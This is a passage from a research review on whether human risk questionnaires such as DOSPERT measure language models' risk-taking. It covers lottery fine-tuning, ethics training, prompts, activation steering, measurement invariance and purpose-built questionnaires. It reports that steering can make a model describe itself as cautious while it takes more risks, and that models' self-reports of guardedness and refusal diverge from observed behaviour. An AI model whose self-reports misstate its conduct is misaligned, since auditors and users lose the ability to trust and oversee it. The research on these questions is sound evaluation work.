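| Model | Before training | After γ = −5 | After γ = 0.71 | After γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.76 | 30.92 | 26.28 | 26.14 |
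| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.92 | 29.56 | 26.66 | 26.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.64 | 28.92 | 25.20 | 24.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.72 | 28.14 | 23.56 | 22.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.84 | 31.08 | 28.16 | 27.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.92 | 28.60 | 23.54 | 23.56 |

Training with γ = −5 raised all six scores by 2.6 to 5.4 points. The scale includes gambles much like the training lotteries, so this is a fairly easy test.

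Training toward the two risk-averse targets had little effect on the scores. Training with γ = 1 lowered every score, but by no more than 1.6 points, and training with γ = 0.71 lowered four and raised two. The small change is unsurprising for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, because its original choices already implied a value of about $145 for the example gamble. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more puzzling, because its score fell slightly when it should have risen. Its original choices implied a value of about $123, so it was already more risk-averse than both targets.

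An aggressive prompt had raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by four times as much as this training did. A high score could therefore come from a model that gambles or from one whose system prompt mentions traders.

### Training for ethical behaviour

The December 2025 version of *AI as Decision-Maker*, by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, covers 50 models and examines whether the training companies use to make models harmless, helpful and honest also makes them more cautious with money.

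Two of its five measures are self-ratings: a choice between risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-loving, and a rating of willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. The other three are hypothetical choices: how much of $10 to stake on a gamble, which of six gambles to take, and how much to put into a stock index fund instead of Treasury bonds.

For their most detailed test, Ouyang and colleagues chose Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 because its developer had given it few ethical constraints. They trained it on 178 examples, each pairing a good reply with a bad one, such as a refusal to explain bomb-making and a set of instructions for it. The model picked the good reply about half the time before training, no better than chance, and at least 95% of the time afterwards.

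| Measure | Kind | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | self-rating | mixed, leaning slightly towards risk-loving | always risk-averse |
| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | self-rating | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Dollars staked out of 10 | choice | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Gamble chosen, 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | choice | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in the index fund, 0 to 10 | choice | 5.84 | 3.49 |

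Both self-ratings moved in the same direction as all three choices, although the training targeted neither. This is the clearest case of self-report and behaviour agreeing under an intervention. Some of the harmlessness examples contained the word "risk", but versions of the model trained only on the helpfulness or honesty examples, which did not contain the word, also became more risk-averse.

Part of the agreement could be a response bias. In four of the five measures, the cautious answer is a low number or an early letter, so a model that had only come to prefer those would look more cautious on all four. The self-description is less open to this bias, because Ouyang and colleagues shuffled its three options and the model replied in words. General pessimism could also explain some of the agreement. After training, Mistral's score on a test of sentiment fell from 70% to 17%, although the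 other models they trained had no such drop.

Those other models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Qwen model. Across all five, Ouyang and colleagues estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. They used up to 500 answers per model and task, but each model has only one change in its ethics score, so the estimate depends on five data points. GPT-4o's score hardly changed because it was above 90% from the start.

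### Prompts

Changing a prompt is much easier than retraining a model. Earlier persona experiments by Han and colleagues changed models' self-reports without reliably changing how many cards they turned over. More direct instructions can change the choices of at least some models.

Ouyang and colleagues told Mistral what attitude to take towards risk, then had it choose how much of its $10 to stake. The untrained model staked $8.16 when told to be risk-loving, $7.16 when told to be risk-neutral and $1.78 when told to be risk-averse. The version trained on all the ethical examples staked nothing under any of the three instructions. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as a lasting aversion to risk, but the model may just have become worse at following instructions on this task. The effect also depended on the training examples, since a model trained on harmlessness alone staked $9.00 when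 told to be risk-loving, more than the untrained one.

Wang, Li and Chen put up to 40 of an imaginary decision-maker's choices into the prompt and asked the model to follow the same attitude to risk. Adding examples did not improve the match with the decision-maker's later choices, but training on the same kind of data reliably changed the model's choices.

Kocielnik and colleagues compared how prompts affected models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour. Their four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, took DOSPERT, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and the card and balloon tasks. Some prompts gave instructions for a task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Others described a kind of person, such as someone who seeks thrills and adventure. Each prompt had a risk-seeking and a cautious version, and the researchers measured how much the log-odds of a risky answer changed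 between the two.

If b is the change in behaviour and s the change in self-report, the behavioural share of a prompt's effect is

b / (|b| + |s|)

The median share was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for descriptions of a person. With descriptions of a person, behaviour changed only about 18% as much as self-report. These values depend on how the researchers built the scores. For example, their personality score adds up five traits, which makes its changes larger than an average would. The gap between the two kinds of prompt is more informative because both used the same scores.

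No share was negative, so the descriptions tended to push choices in the intended direction, but they changed the model's self-reports much more.

### Activation steering

The same prompt can affect a model differently in different tasks. A description of a daring person might lead to daring answers on a questionnaire, because the questionnaire also describes people, but seem irrelevant to a card game. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore used activation steering to apply the same change in both settings.

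At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers recorded these while the model read risk-seeking text and again while it read cautious text. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction v, which they scaled to length 1. While the model answered a question or did a task, they changed its activations h in a set of middle layers to

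h + ασv

Here σ is the typical variation of the activations along v, and α is the dose, normally 1. The researchers ran every test twice, once with α and once with −α. The difference between the two scores, called the swing, shows how strongly the direction affects the output. The questionnaires and tasks were in separate prompts, so neither could prime the other.

They built directions from four kinds of source: task instructions, descriptions of risk-takers, Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers but worded without any mention of risk, and the model's own choices. For the last kind, they split a set of card-game boards into those on which the model would turn over many cards and those on which it would turn over few, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They built a matching set for the balloon task.

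Any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its answers somewhat, so a swing above zero proves little. As a control, Kocielnik and colleagues steered each model along eight random directions at the same dose. They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random swing. For example, if the random swings on a task averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, a swing of 0.2 would not count, even if it appeared consistently, because a random direction could plausibly produce it.

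The table gives median swings in these standard deviations. For the model's own choices, the last two columns give the range over four directions instead.

| Source of the direction | Behaviour: cases beyond the control | Behaviour: swing | DOSPERT: swing | Big Five: swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 33.4 | 6.9 |
| Model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.3 to 5.5 | 0.9 to 4.0 |
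| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 8.9 |

Directions built from descriptions or personality profiles changed self-reports more than the control did in 31 of 40 cases, but changed behaviour more than the control did in none of the 40. This is the false alarm, in which questionnaire scores would suggest a bolder model even though the model played as before. Response bias is probably not the whole explanation, because scores also moved on the Big Five questionnaire, which has reverse-keyed items. Too low a dose does not explain the result either, because the average effect on behaviour stayed within the range of the random directions at up to eight times the normal dose.

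Directions built from the model's own choices failed in the opposite way. They changed its behaviour in every case, but most of their effects on self-report were no larger than those of random directions. An auditor who relied on DOSPERT would have missed a large change in how the model played.

That failure is weaker evidence against DOSPERT than it looks, because these directions do not represent risk-taking in general. A direction built from the card game kept almost none of its effect on the balloon task, and vice versa. On average, only 7% of the effect carried over. There is little reason to expect a direction that barely carries over between two games to change answers about unprotected sex or tax returns. The card game's boards also differed in their payoffs and number of bad cards, so its direction may partly represent how favourable the board is. Adding it could then make the model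 play as if the odds had improved, without making it more willing to take risks.

The DOSPERT column needs some caution. Dividing by the random swings put the four models on a common scale for the other three measures, as intended, but made them less comparable on DOSPERT, where the ratio between the most and least responsive model rose from 4.2 to 5.7. Kocielnik and colleagues describe pooled DOSPERT effects as the weakest in the study. The counts of cases are more reliable because each case compares a model with its own random directions.

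### Were the task instructions an exception?

Only the task instructions changed both behaviour and self-report. They may have changed a model's general attitude to risk, or only made it favour larger numbers. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible mentions a large quantity, and a model that favoured larger numbers would turn over more cards.

To test this, the researchers built 12 directions for surface features such as quantities, task wording and answer format. They then removed whatever a steering direction had in common with them. If q is a surface direction of length 1, the cleaned version of v is

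v − (v · q)q

When several surface directions were used, they were first adjusted so that they did not overlap, and the part shared with each was then removed from the directions being tested. After this, the directions built from task instructions kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 18% to 47%) and no longer exceeded the control at any dose, but they kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-report. Directions built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect on behaviour.

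In this game, a player takes more risk by turning over more cards, so quantity is not just a surface feature. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that removing it may also have removed some risk-taking. The 32% may therefore understate how much of the effect concerned risk. The result still rules out the simplest explanation, that the instructions changed a broad attitude which then showed up everywhere.

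### Setting answers against choices

The directions that changed behaviour and those that changed self-report were close to perpendicular. Removing from one kind everything it shared with the other left between 92% and 102% of its effect. The researchers could therefore combine a behaviour direction B with a self-report direction S and control the two almost independently:

(1 − β)B + βS or (1 − β)B − βS

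The weight β ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. With the plus sign, answers and choices both moved in the intended direction in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89% depending on the model). These rates don't measure the size of the changes. A larger β made opposite movements more common but weakened the effect on behaviour.

Someone with access to a model's activations could make it rate itself as more cautious while it took more risks. The developer of a commercial chatbot has this access, but ordinary users do not. Of the four models, Qwen's answers could be separated from its choices without difficulty, while Ministral's were the hardest to separate, partly because the directions that changed its behaviour also changed its self-reports a little. Self-reports and behaviour are therefore not completely independent, but the link between them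 was too weak to prevent the researchers from separating them.

### Why training and steering gave different results

Betley and colleagues trained models on choices, as did Wang, Li and Chen, and in both studies the models' self-reports shifted to match. Kocielnik and colleagues instead steered models along directions derived from choices, and the self-reports mostly did not shift to match. The studies differ in at least four ways.

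The choice of models probably isn't the main reason, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appear in both the lottery-training study and the steering study. Training them to seek risk raised their Grable and Lytton scores by 5.4 and 3.3 points, respectively, so models of this size can show the link. Lindsey's results on introspection suggest that more capable models may show it more strongly, but nobody has steered a leading commercial model this way and then given it DOSPERT.

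The difference between the interventions is a more likely explanation. Steering adds one fixed direction, taken from a few dozen game boards, to some of the middle layers. Training adjusts weights throughout the model until its choices match the target's on a large set of lotteries with varying payoffs and probabilities. To match them all, the model may have to learn something more general than a habit of naming high numbers. On lotteries with four options instead of two, the retrained models chose the target's option 71% to 94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The steering directions hardly transferred from the card task to the balloon task.

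The self-report questions also differed. A model that calls itself risk-seeking is giving one broad description of itself, and many of the Grable and Lytton questions resemble the lotteries used in training. The steering study averaged DOSPERT over its five domains, so if steering had changed only the financial answers, as the lottery training mostly did, the average would have changed by only a fifth as much. A small financial effect is possible, since some of the own-choice directions came close to the control threshold on DOSPERT or exceeded it.

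The difference between the intervention and the test may explain much of the rest. Answers to financial questions shifted with training on financial choices, while answers about health, ethics and recreation moved less. This suggests that a questionnaire is most likely to detect a change in risk-taking when its items resemble the situations in which the change occurred, but an auditor often won't know what those situations are.

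Researchers could settle most of the disagreement by training a model on risky lotteries, then measuring its answers in each DOSPERT domain and its choices in tasks it was not trained on. They would also compare the change in its activations with the steering directions. If training had linked self-report to behaviour, as Kocielnik and colleagues suggest it might, steering the trained model along a direction derived from its own choices should now change its questionnaire answers too.

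## Do the questions fit a language model, and would purpose-built ones work better?

Most DOSPERT items describe things a language model cannot do, such as riding a motorcycle, so it is often unclear what the model's answers refer to. Some researchers therefore want to replace human questionnaires with ones written for models. One such questionnaire, tested on 25 models in 2026, was highly reliable, but its scores were almost unrelated to people's ratings of the same models' behaviour.

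### What the items could mean for a model

The recreational and health items all involve a danger to the respondent's body, and a language model has no body. A person who skis down a slope beyond their ability, for example, may break a leg. Software could in principle fly a small plane, but the danger would be to other people.

DOSPERT's original design uses a regression to estimate b, the weight a respondent gives to perceived risk. If every activity is equally harmless to the respondent, perceived risk doesn't vary and b can't be estimated.

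All six financial items in DOSPERT set the stake as a share of the respondent's income. One asks about betting a day's income at the horse races. A model with no income would be betting nothing, so answering "extremely likely" would be no more reckless than answering "extremely unlikely". The model might instead answer as if it had an income, but its answer would then depend on that made-up income.

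The ethical items measure both scruples and fear of getting caught. Someone who takes a questionable tax deduction risks a penalty, but if a model prepares the return, the penalty falls on the user. So the model's answer can express disapproval of tax evasion, but not willingness to take a legal risk of its own.

The social items fit best. A chat assistant can disagree with an authority figure or defend an unpopular opinion, though it cannot move away from its extended family. On a generous count, an assistant could do some version of about five of the 30 activities, which is poor content validity for a scale about the respondent's own conduct. Those five include two from the ethical domain, passing off somebody else's work as its own and revealing a secret.

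A model's answer of "unlikely" to a question about taking a skydiving class could be a report about the model, a guess about a typical person, or advice to the user.

A model that answers a question about skydiving as a report about itself should choose "extremely unlikely", because it cannot skydive. If it read every item this way, it would get the lowest possible recreational score without being cautious. Zeng and colleagues tested 12 models, and all of them had recreational scores well above the minimum, so none read every item this way.

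If the answer is a guess about a typical person, an accurate model would score close to the human average. The ethical scores in that study were far below it. They look more like advice, because an assistant that discourages cheating would answer "extremely unlikely" whatever most people do. But the models' average recreational score was above the midpoint, and advice to a stranger would probably be more cautious than that.

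A model may therefore interpret different items in different ways, in which case its total score adds up answers to different questions. Researchers could test this by asking the model separately how likely a typical adult is to take the class and how likely it would be to recommend the class. They could then see which set of answers is closer to those it gives to the ordinary wording.

### Measurement invariance

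A scale has measurement invariance if its items relate to the trait in the same way in two groups. More exactly, people and models with the same level of the trait should have the same probabilities of giving each answer. If F is the distribution of answers X, θ the trait and g the group, the requirement is

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

for every level of the trait and every group. Once we know θ, it should make no difference whether the respondent is a person or a model.

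Researchers usually test this with a simpler equation for each item i:

answer = cᵢ + λᵢθ + εᵢ

The intercept cᵢ is the expected answer when θ is zero. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the item reflects the trait, and εᵢ is the remainder. Suppose people's answers to the skydiving item follow 3 + 1.2θ, where θ is zero for an average person. A fairly bold person with θ = 1 would answer 4.2 on average. A model that takes the question literally has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0, so it answers 1 whatever its attitude to risk.

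A less severe failure affects only the intercept. Suppose models' answers rise with θ just as people's do, but are one point lower throughout because the models treat the question as a request for advice. Researchers could still study how the models' scores relate to other measures. But if they compared the average model with the average person, they would mistake the lower intercept for caution.

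No published study appears to have tested DOSPERT for invariance between people and models. The tests so far concern personality questionnaires. In their 2023 persona experiment, Sühr and colleagues found that no model reproduced the structure of human answers to a Big Five questionnaire. They also measured how well the intended structure fitted each group's answers, requiring a comparative fit index of at least 0.95. The table gives the results when the models could see their earlier answers.

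| Respondents | Average alpha | Fit, each trait separately | Fit, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 (a different questionnaire) |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst fit, so a researcher who checked only alpha would have picked it as the best respondent. The human answers also missed the threshold, and GPT-4 nearly matched them on single traits. When the analysis divided each trait into three narrower ones, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4.

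This last contrast may exaggerate the difference. If the three narrower traits are free to correlate, the one-trait model is a special case of the three-trait model, so dividing the trait should hardly ever reduce the fit. The drop for GPT-4 suggests that the analysis treated the narrower traits as unrelated or that the estimation went wrong. The full version of the human model, which also includes a factor for acquiescence, provides firmer evidence. It fitted the human answers acceptably or nearly so, but the estimation failed to reach a solution for any of the language models.

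*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people in the UK with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The study used a 60-item questionnaire on six personality traits and a 42-item one on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made a factor analysis impossible. On the dark traits, the other two models' answers were too weakly related to suggest any underlying factor.

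On the six-trait questionnaire, the intended structure fitted the human answers only moderately, with a fit index of 0.75. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the analysis produced correlations above 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it reached no solution. The next step would normally be a formal test of invariance, which compares the loadings and intercepts directly. Neither research team could run it, because the structure first has to fit the human and model answers separately.

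Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of one item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. Over 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

These results show that researchers cannot interpret a model's scores the way they interpret a person's. They are weaker evidence that models lack stable traits, because repeated runs of a model with a fixed personality would show no structure either. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, gave identical answers, which made the analysis impossible but are also what a perfectly consistent respondent would give.

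### The case for and against AI-specific tests

Sühr and colleagues argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead.

Their argument has two parts. First, psychologists choose and calibrate items using a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model does not belong to it. Second, the trait itself may not apply to models. Researchers identified human traits by studying how people, who have bodies and social lives, differ from one another, and models may differ along other dimensions. Either problem alone would make it unsafe to interpret a model's score as if it were a person's.

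They also object that many studies could hardly have produced a negative result. On a balanced personality questionnaire, a model that gives the same answer to every item scores exactly at the midpoint, which is close to the human average. A human-like average score is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

A test written for language models would face problems that Sühr and colleagues leave open. Researchers would have to decide whether a model counts as an individual or a population, and what a representative sample of models would be when thousands of them derive from a few originals. Models also change so quickly that a calibration might soon be out of date. The test might not work equally well for all models, because developers train them on different data.

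In *Is Machine Psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues argue that the use of human tests on models should meet standards comparable to those psychologists have developed over decades. Under the existing standards for human tests, developers should define the trait explicitly, validate the test in the population concerned, administer it consistently and deal with sources of bias. The DOSPERT studies of language models only partly meet these standards. Zeng and colleagues, for instance, did not report their sampling settings.

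Human scales have an advantage over new questionnaires because psychologists already know their structure and have scores from thousands of people for comparison. Serapio-García and colleagues add that models learn from human language, which contains a great deal of information about personality. They think researchers should test the established scales for reliability and validity in each model, instead of assuming that they do or don't work.

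This is a reasonable reply, but the scales still have to be shown to be reliable and valid. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. It found moderate reliability, but the scores did not rank the models in the same order as their behaviour on related tasks did.

Human scales make most sense when a researcher wants a model to imitate people, because human scores then provide a standard for judging the imitation. Even then, questionnaire scores can make the imitation look better than it is. Song and colleagues compared models' questionnaire answers with their everyday replies. When they gave the models demographic personas, the questionnaire answers shifted much as real people's do, but the probabilities of the everyday replies did not shift that way.

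### A questionnaire about model behaviour

If models' self-reports fail to predict their behaviour mainly because the questions were written for humans, questions about what models do should work better. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

Contreras began with 12 ways in which earlier research had found that models differ, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. For each one, Contreras wrote 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5 and five scenarios with four possible responses each, for 300 items in total. A typical statement is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." About half of the statements were reverse-keyed. None mentioned feelings or required a body.

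The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations. A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that measured them best. The same factors appeared in both halves of the runs, and they did not match the Big Five.

To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. In all, 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the five factors. The table shows how well the models' self-reports agreed with these ratings.

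| Factor | A high score means | Alpha | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | stays within the request and withholds judgement | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
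| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, introductions and offers | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The average correlation was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), which is too low to be explained by noise in the human ratings. The guardedness ratings, for example, had a reliability of 0.62, so they could have correlated with a perfect self-report at about √0.62, or 0.79, but their actual correlation was slightly negative.

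Guardedness is the factor closest to caution, so this result matters most for risk questionnaires. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

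Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 70% of the maximum possible given the noise in the ratings. But the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity also barely predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12), and the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models in the analysis.

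Three language models also rated all the replies. Their ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the tested models' self-reports, compared with 0.18 for the human ratings. A developer who checked a questionnaire only against automated ratings could have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked.

Contreras concludes that borrowed human questions can't explain the gap between self-report and behaviour. The gap remained without those questions, so they aren't its only cause, but the study doesn't rule out that they contribute to it. A DOSPERT item could fail both because it makes no sense for a model and because the model describes itself inaccurately, and fixing the first problem would leave the second. Contreras does not claim that the new items predict behaviour better or worse than human ones.

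The agreement may be weak partly because the questions are so general, since "I tend to" covers many situations. Kocielnik and colleagues got somewhat better results with questions about the task itself. Twenty requests may also have been too few to reveal the models' tendencies.

The new questionnaire would not clearly pass the test that Sühr and colleagues applied to human questionnaires, either. Its five-factor structure had a fit index of 0.53 in the strictest analysis, slightly below GPT-4's 0.58 on the human Big Five questionnaire. Contreras relies instead on the finding that the factors replicate, but 25 models are very few for an analysis of 240 statements.

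### Judgements about words

Kriegmair and Wulff had models rate words instead of asking them about themselves. A model can judge that "parachute" is an exciting word without having a body, so this task avoids the three possible readings of the skydiving item.

A small invented example shows how they separate individuality from response bias. Two models rate how exciting two words are on a scale from 1 to 9:

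| | Casino | Parachute | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Word's average | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The overall average rating is 5.5. Model A's ratings average half a point above that, and ratings of "casino" average one point above it, so the expected rating from Model A for "casino" is 5.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 7. The actual rating is 8, and the extra point is specific to this combination of model and word. If Model A answered two points higher on everything, its average would rise but this extra point would stay the same. Repeating each rating shows whether the extra point is stable or noise.

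Kriegmair and Wulff found that such combinations accounted for 16.9% of the variation, and chance cannot explain this. When they simulated ratings without any individuality, the share never exceeded 0.033%. A model's remainders on one scale were also 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own remainders on the other scales as from another model's.

The method suits a purpose-built test because the many items and repeated answers it needs are easy to collect from a model. But none of the study's 14 rating scales measured risk, and rating "casino" as exciting is different from gambling. A version that asked how dangerous various activities are would measure perceived risk but not the attitude to that risk. To get closer to measuring risk-taking, the test would have to ask the model to make decisions.

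### An illustration: a rewritten item

One of DOSPERT's financial items is about investing 5% of one's annual income in a very speculative stock. The version below, an untested illustration, turns it into a decision that an assistant makes for a user.

> You manage $2,000 for Maria, who earns $40,000 a year. She has left the decision to you and has not said how much risk she wants. The money is in a savings account, where it will be worth $2,040 in a year. If you move it into a speculative share, it has a 50% chance of being worth $4,400 in a year and a 50% chance of being worth nothing. Do you move it into the share?

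The share is worth $2,200 on average, so a risk-neutral assistant would buy it and a sufficiently risk-averse one would not. In the reversed version, the money is already in the share and the question is whether to move it into the savings account, so "yes" is the cautious answer. Each question also appears with its answer labels swapped.

| Version | Money starts in | Answer A | Answer B | Riskier answer |
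|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | savings account | yes | no | A |
| 2 | savings account | no | yes | B |
| 3 | share | yes | no | B |
| 4 | share | no | yes | A |

An assistant that consistently prefers the share answers A, B, B, A. One that always picks A makes the riskier choice in two of the four versions, and so does one that always says yes or always says no. This precaution is necessary because five of the 56 models Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number for all 300 personality items. The design does not distinguish a habit of saying no from a preference for leaving money where it is, since both produce the same answers.

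The rewritten item would have to pass at least these checks:

| Check | The item fails if |
|---|---|
| Content | the choice stays the same when the share is certain to double in value, or certain to become worthless |
| Direction and labels | the choice depends on which of the four versions the model sees |
| Wording | a paraphrase, another name or another language changes the choice |
| Arithmetic | models choose the savings account because they miscalculate the average payoff |
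| Refusals | many replies make no choice, for example because the model wants to ask Maria first |
| Other items | the scores disagree with those on other balanced items about users' money |
| Invariance | the item's loading or intercept differs between families of models |
| Behaviour | the score does not predict what the model does with a simulated account in a separate session |
| Intervention | training a model to take more risk with users' money leaves the score unchanged |
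| Improvement | the original DOSPERT item predicts the same behaviour equally well |

Rewriting the item also changes the trait it measures. DOSPERT is about risks to oneself, but this item is about risks taken on someone else's behalf, so the existing human scores can't be used for comparison. Researchers could collect new scores by asking people to answer the item as Maria's adviser.

The behaviour check would probably be the hardest to pass. Contreras's questionnaire did well on internal consistency and replication but failed when checked against people's ratings of the models' replies. Replacing ratings with decisions doesn't guarantee a better measure. Contreras's statements and scenarios covered the same 12 topics but ranked the models in unrelated ways (average correlation −0.07), so at least one of the two formats measured the intended tendencies poorly.
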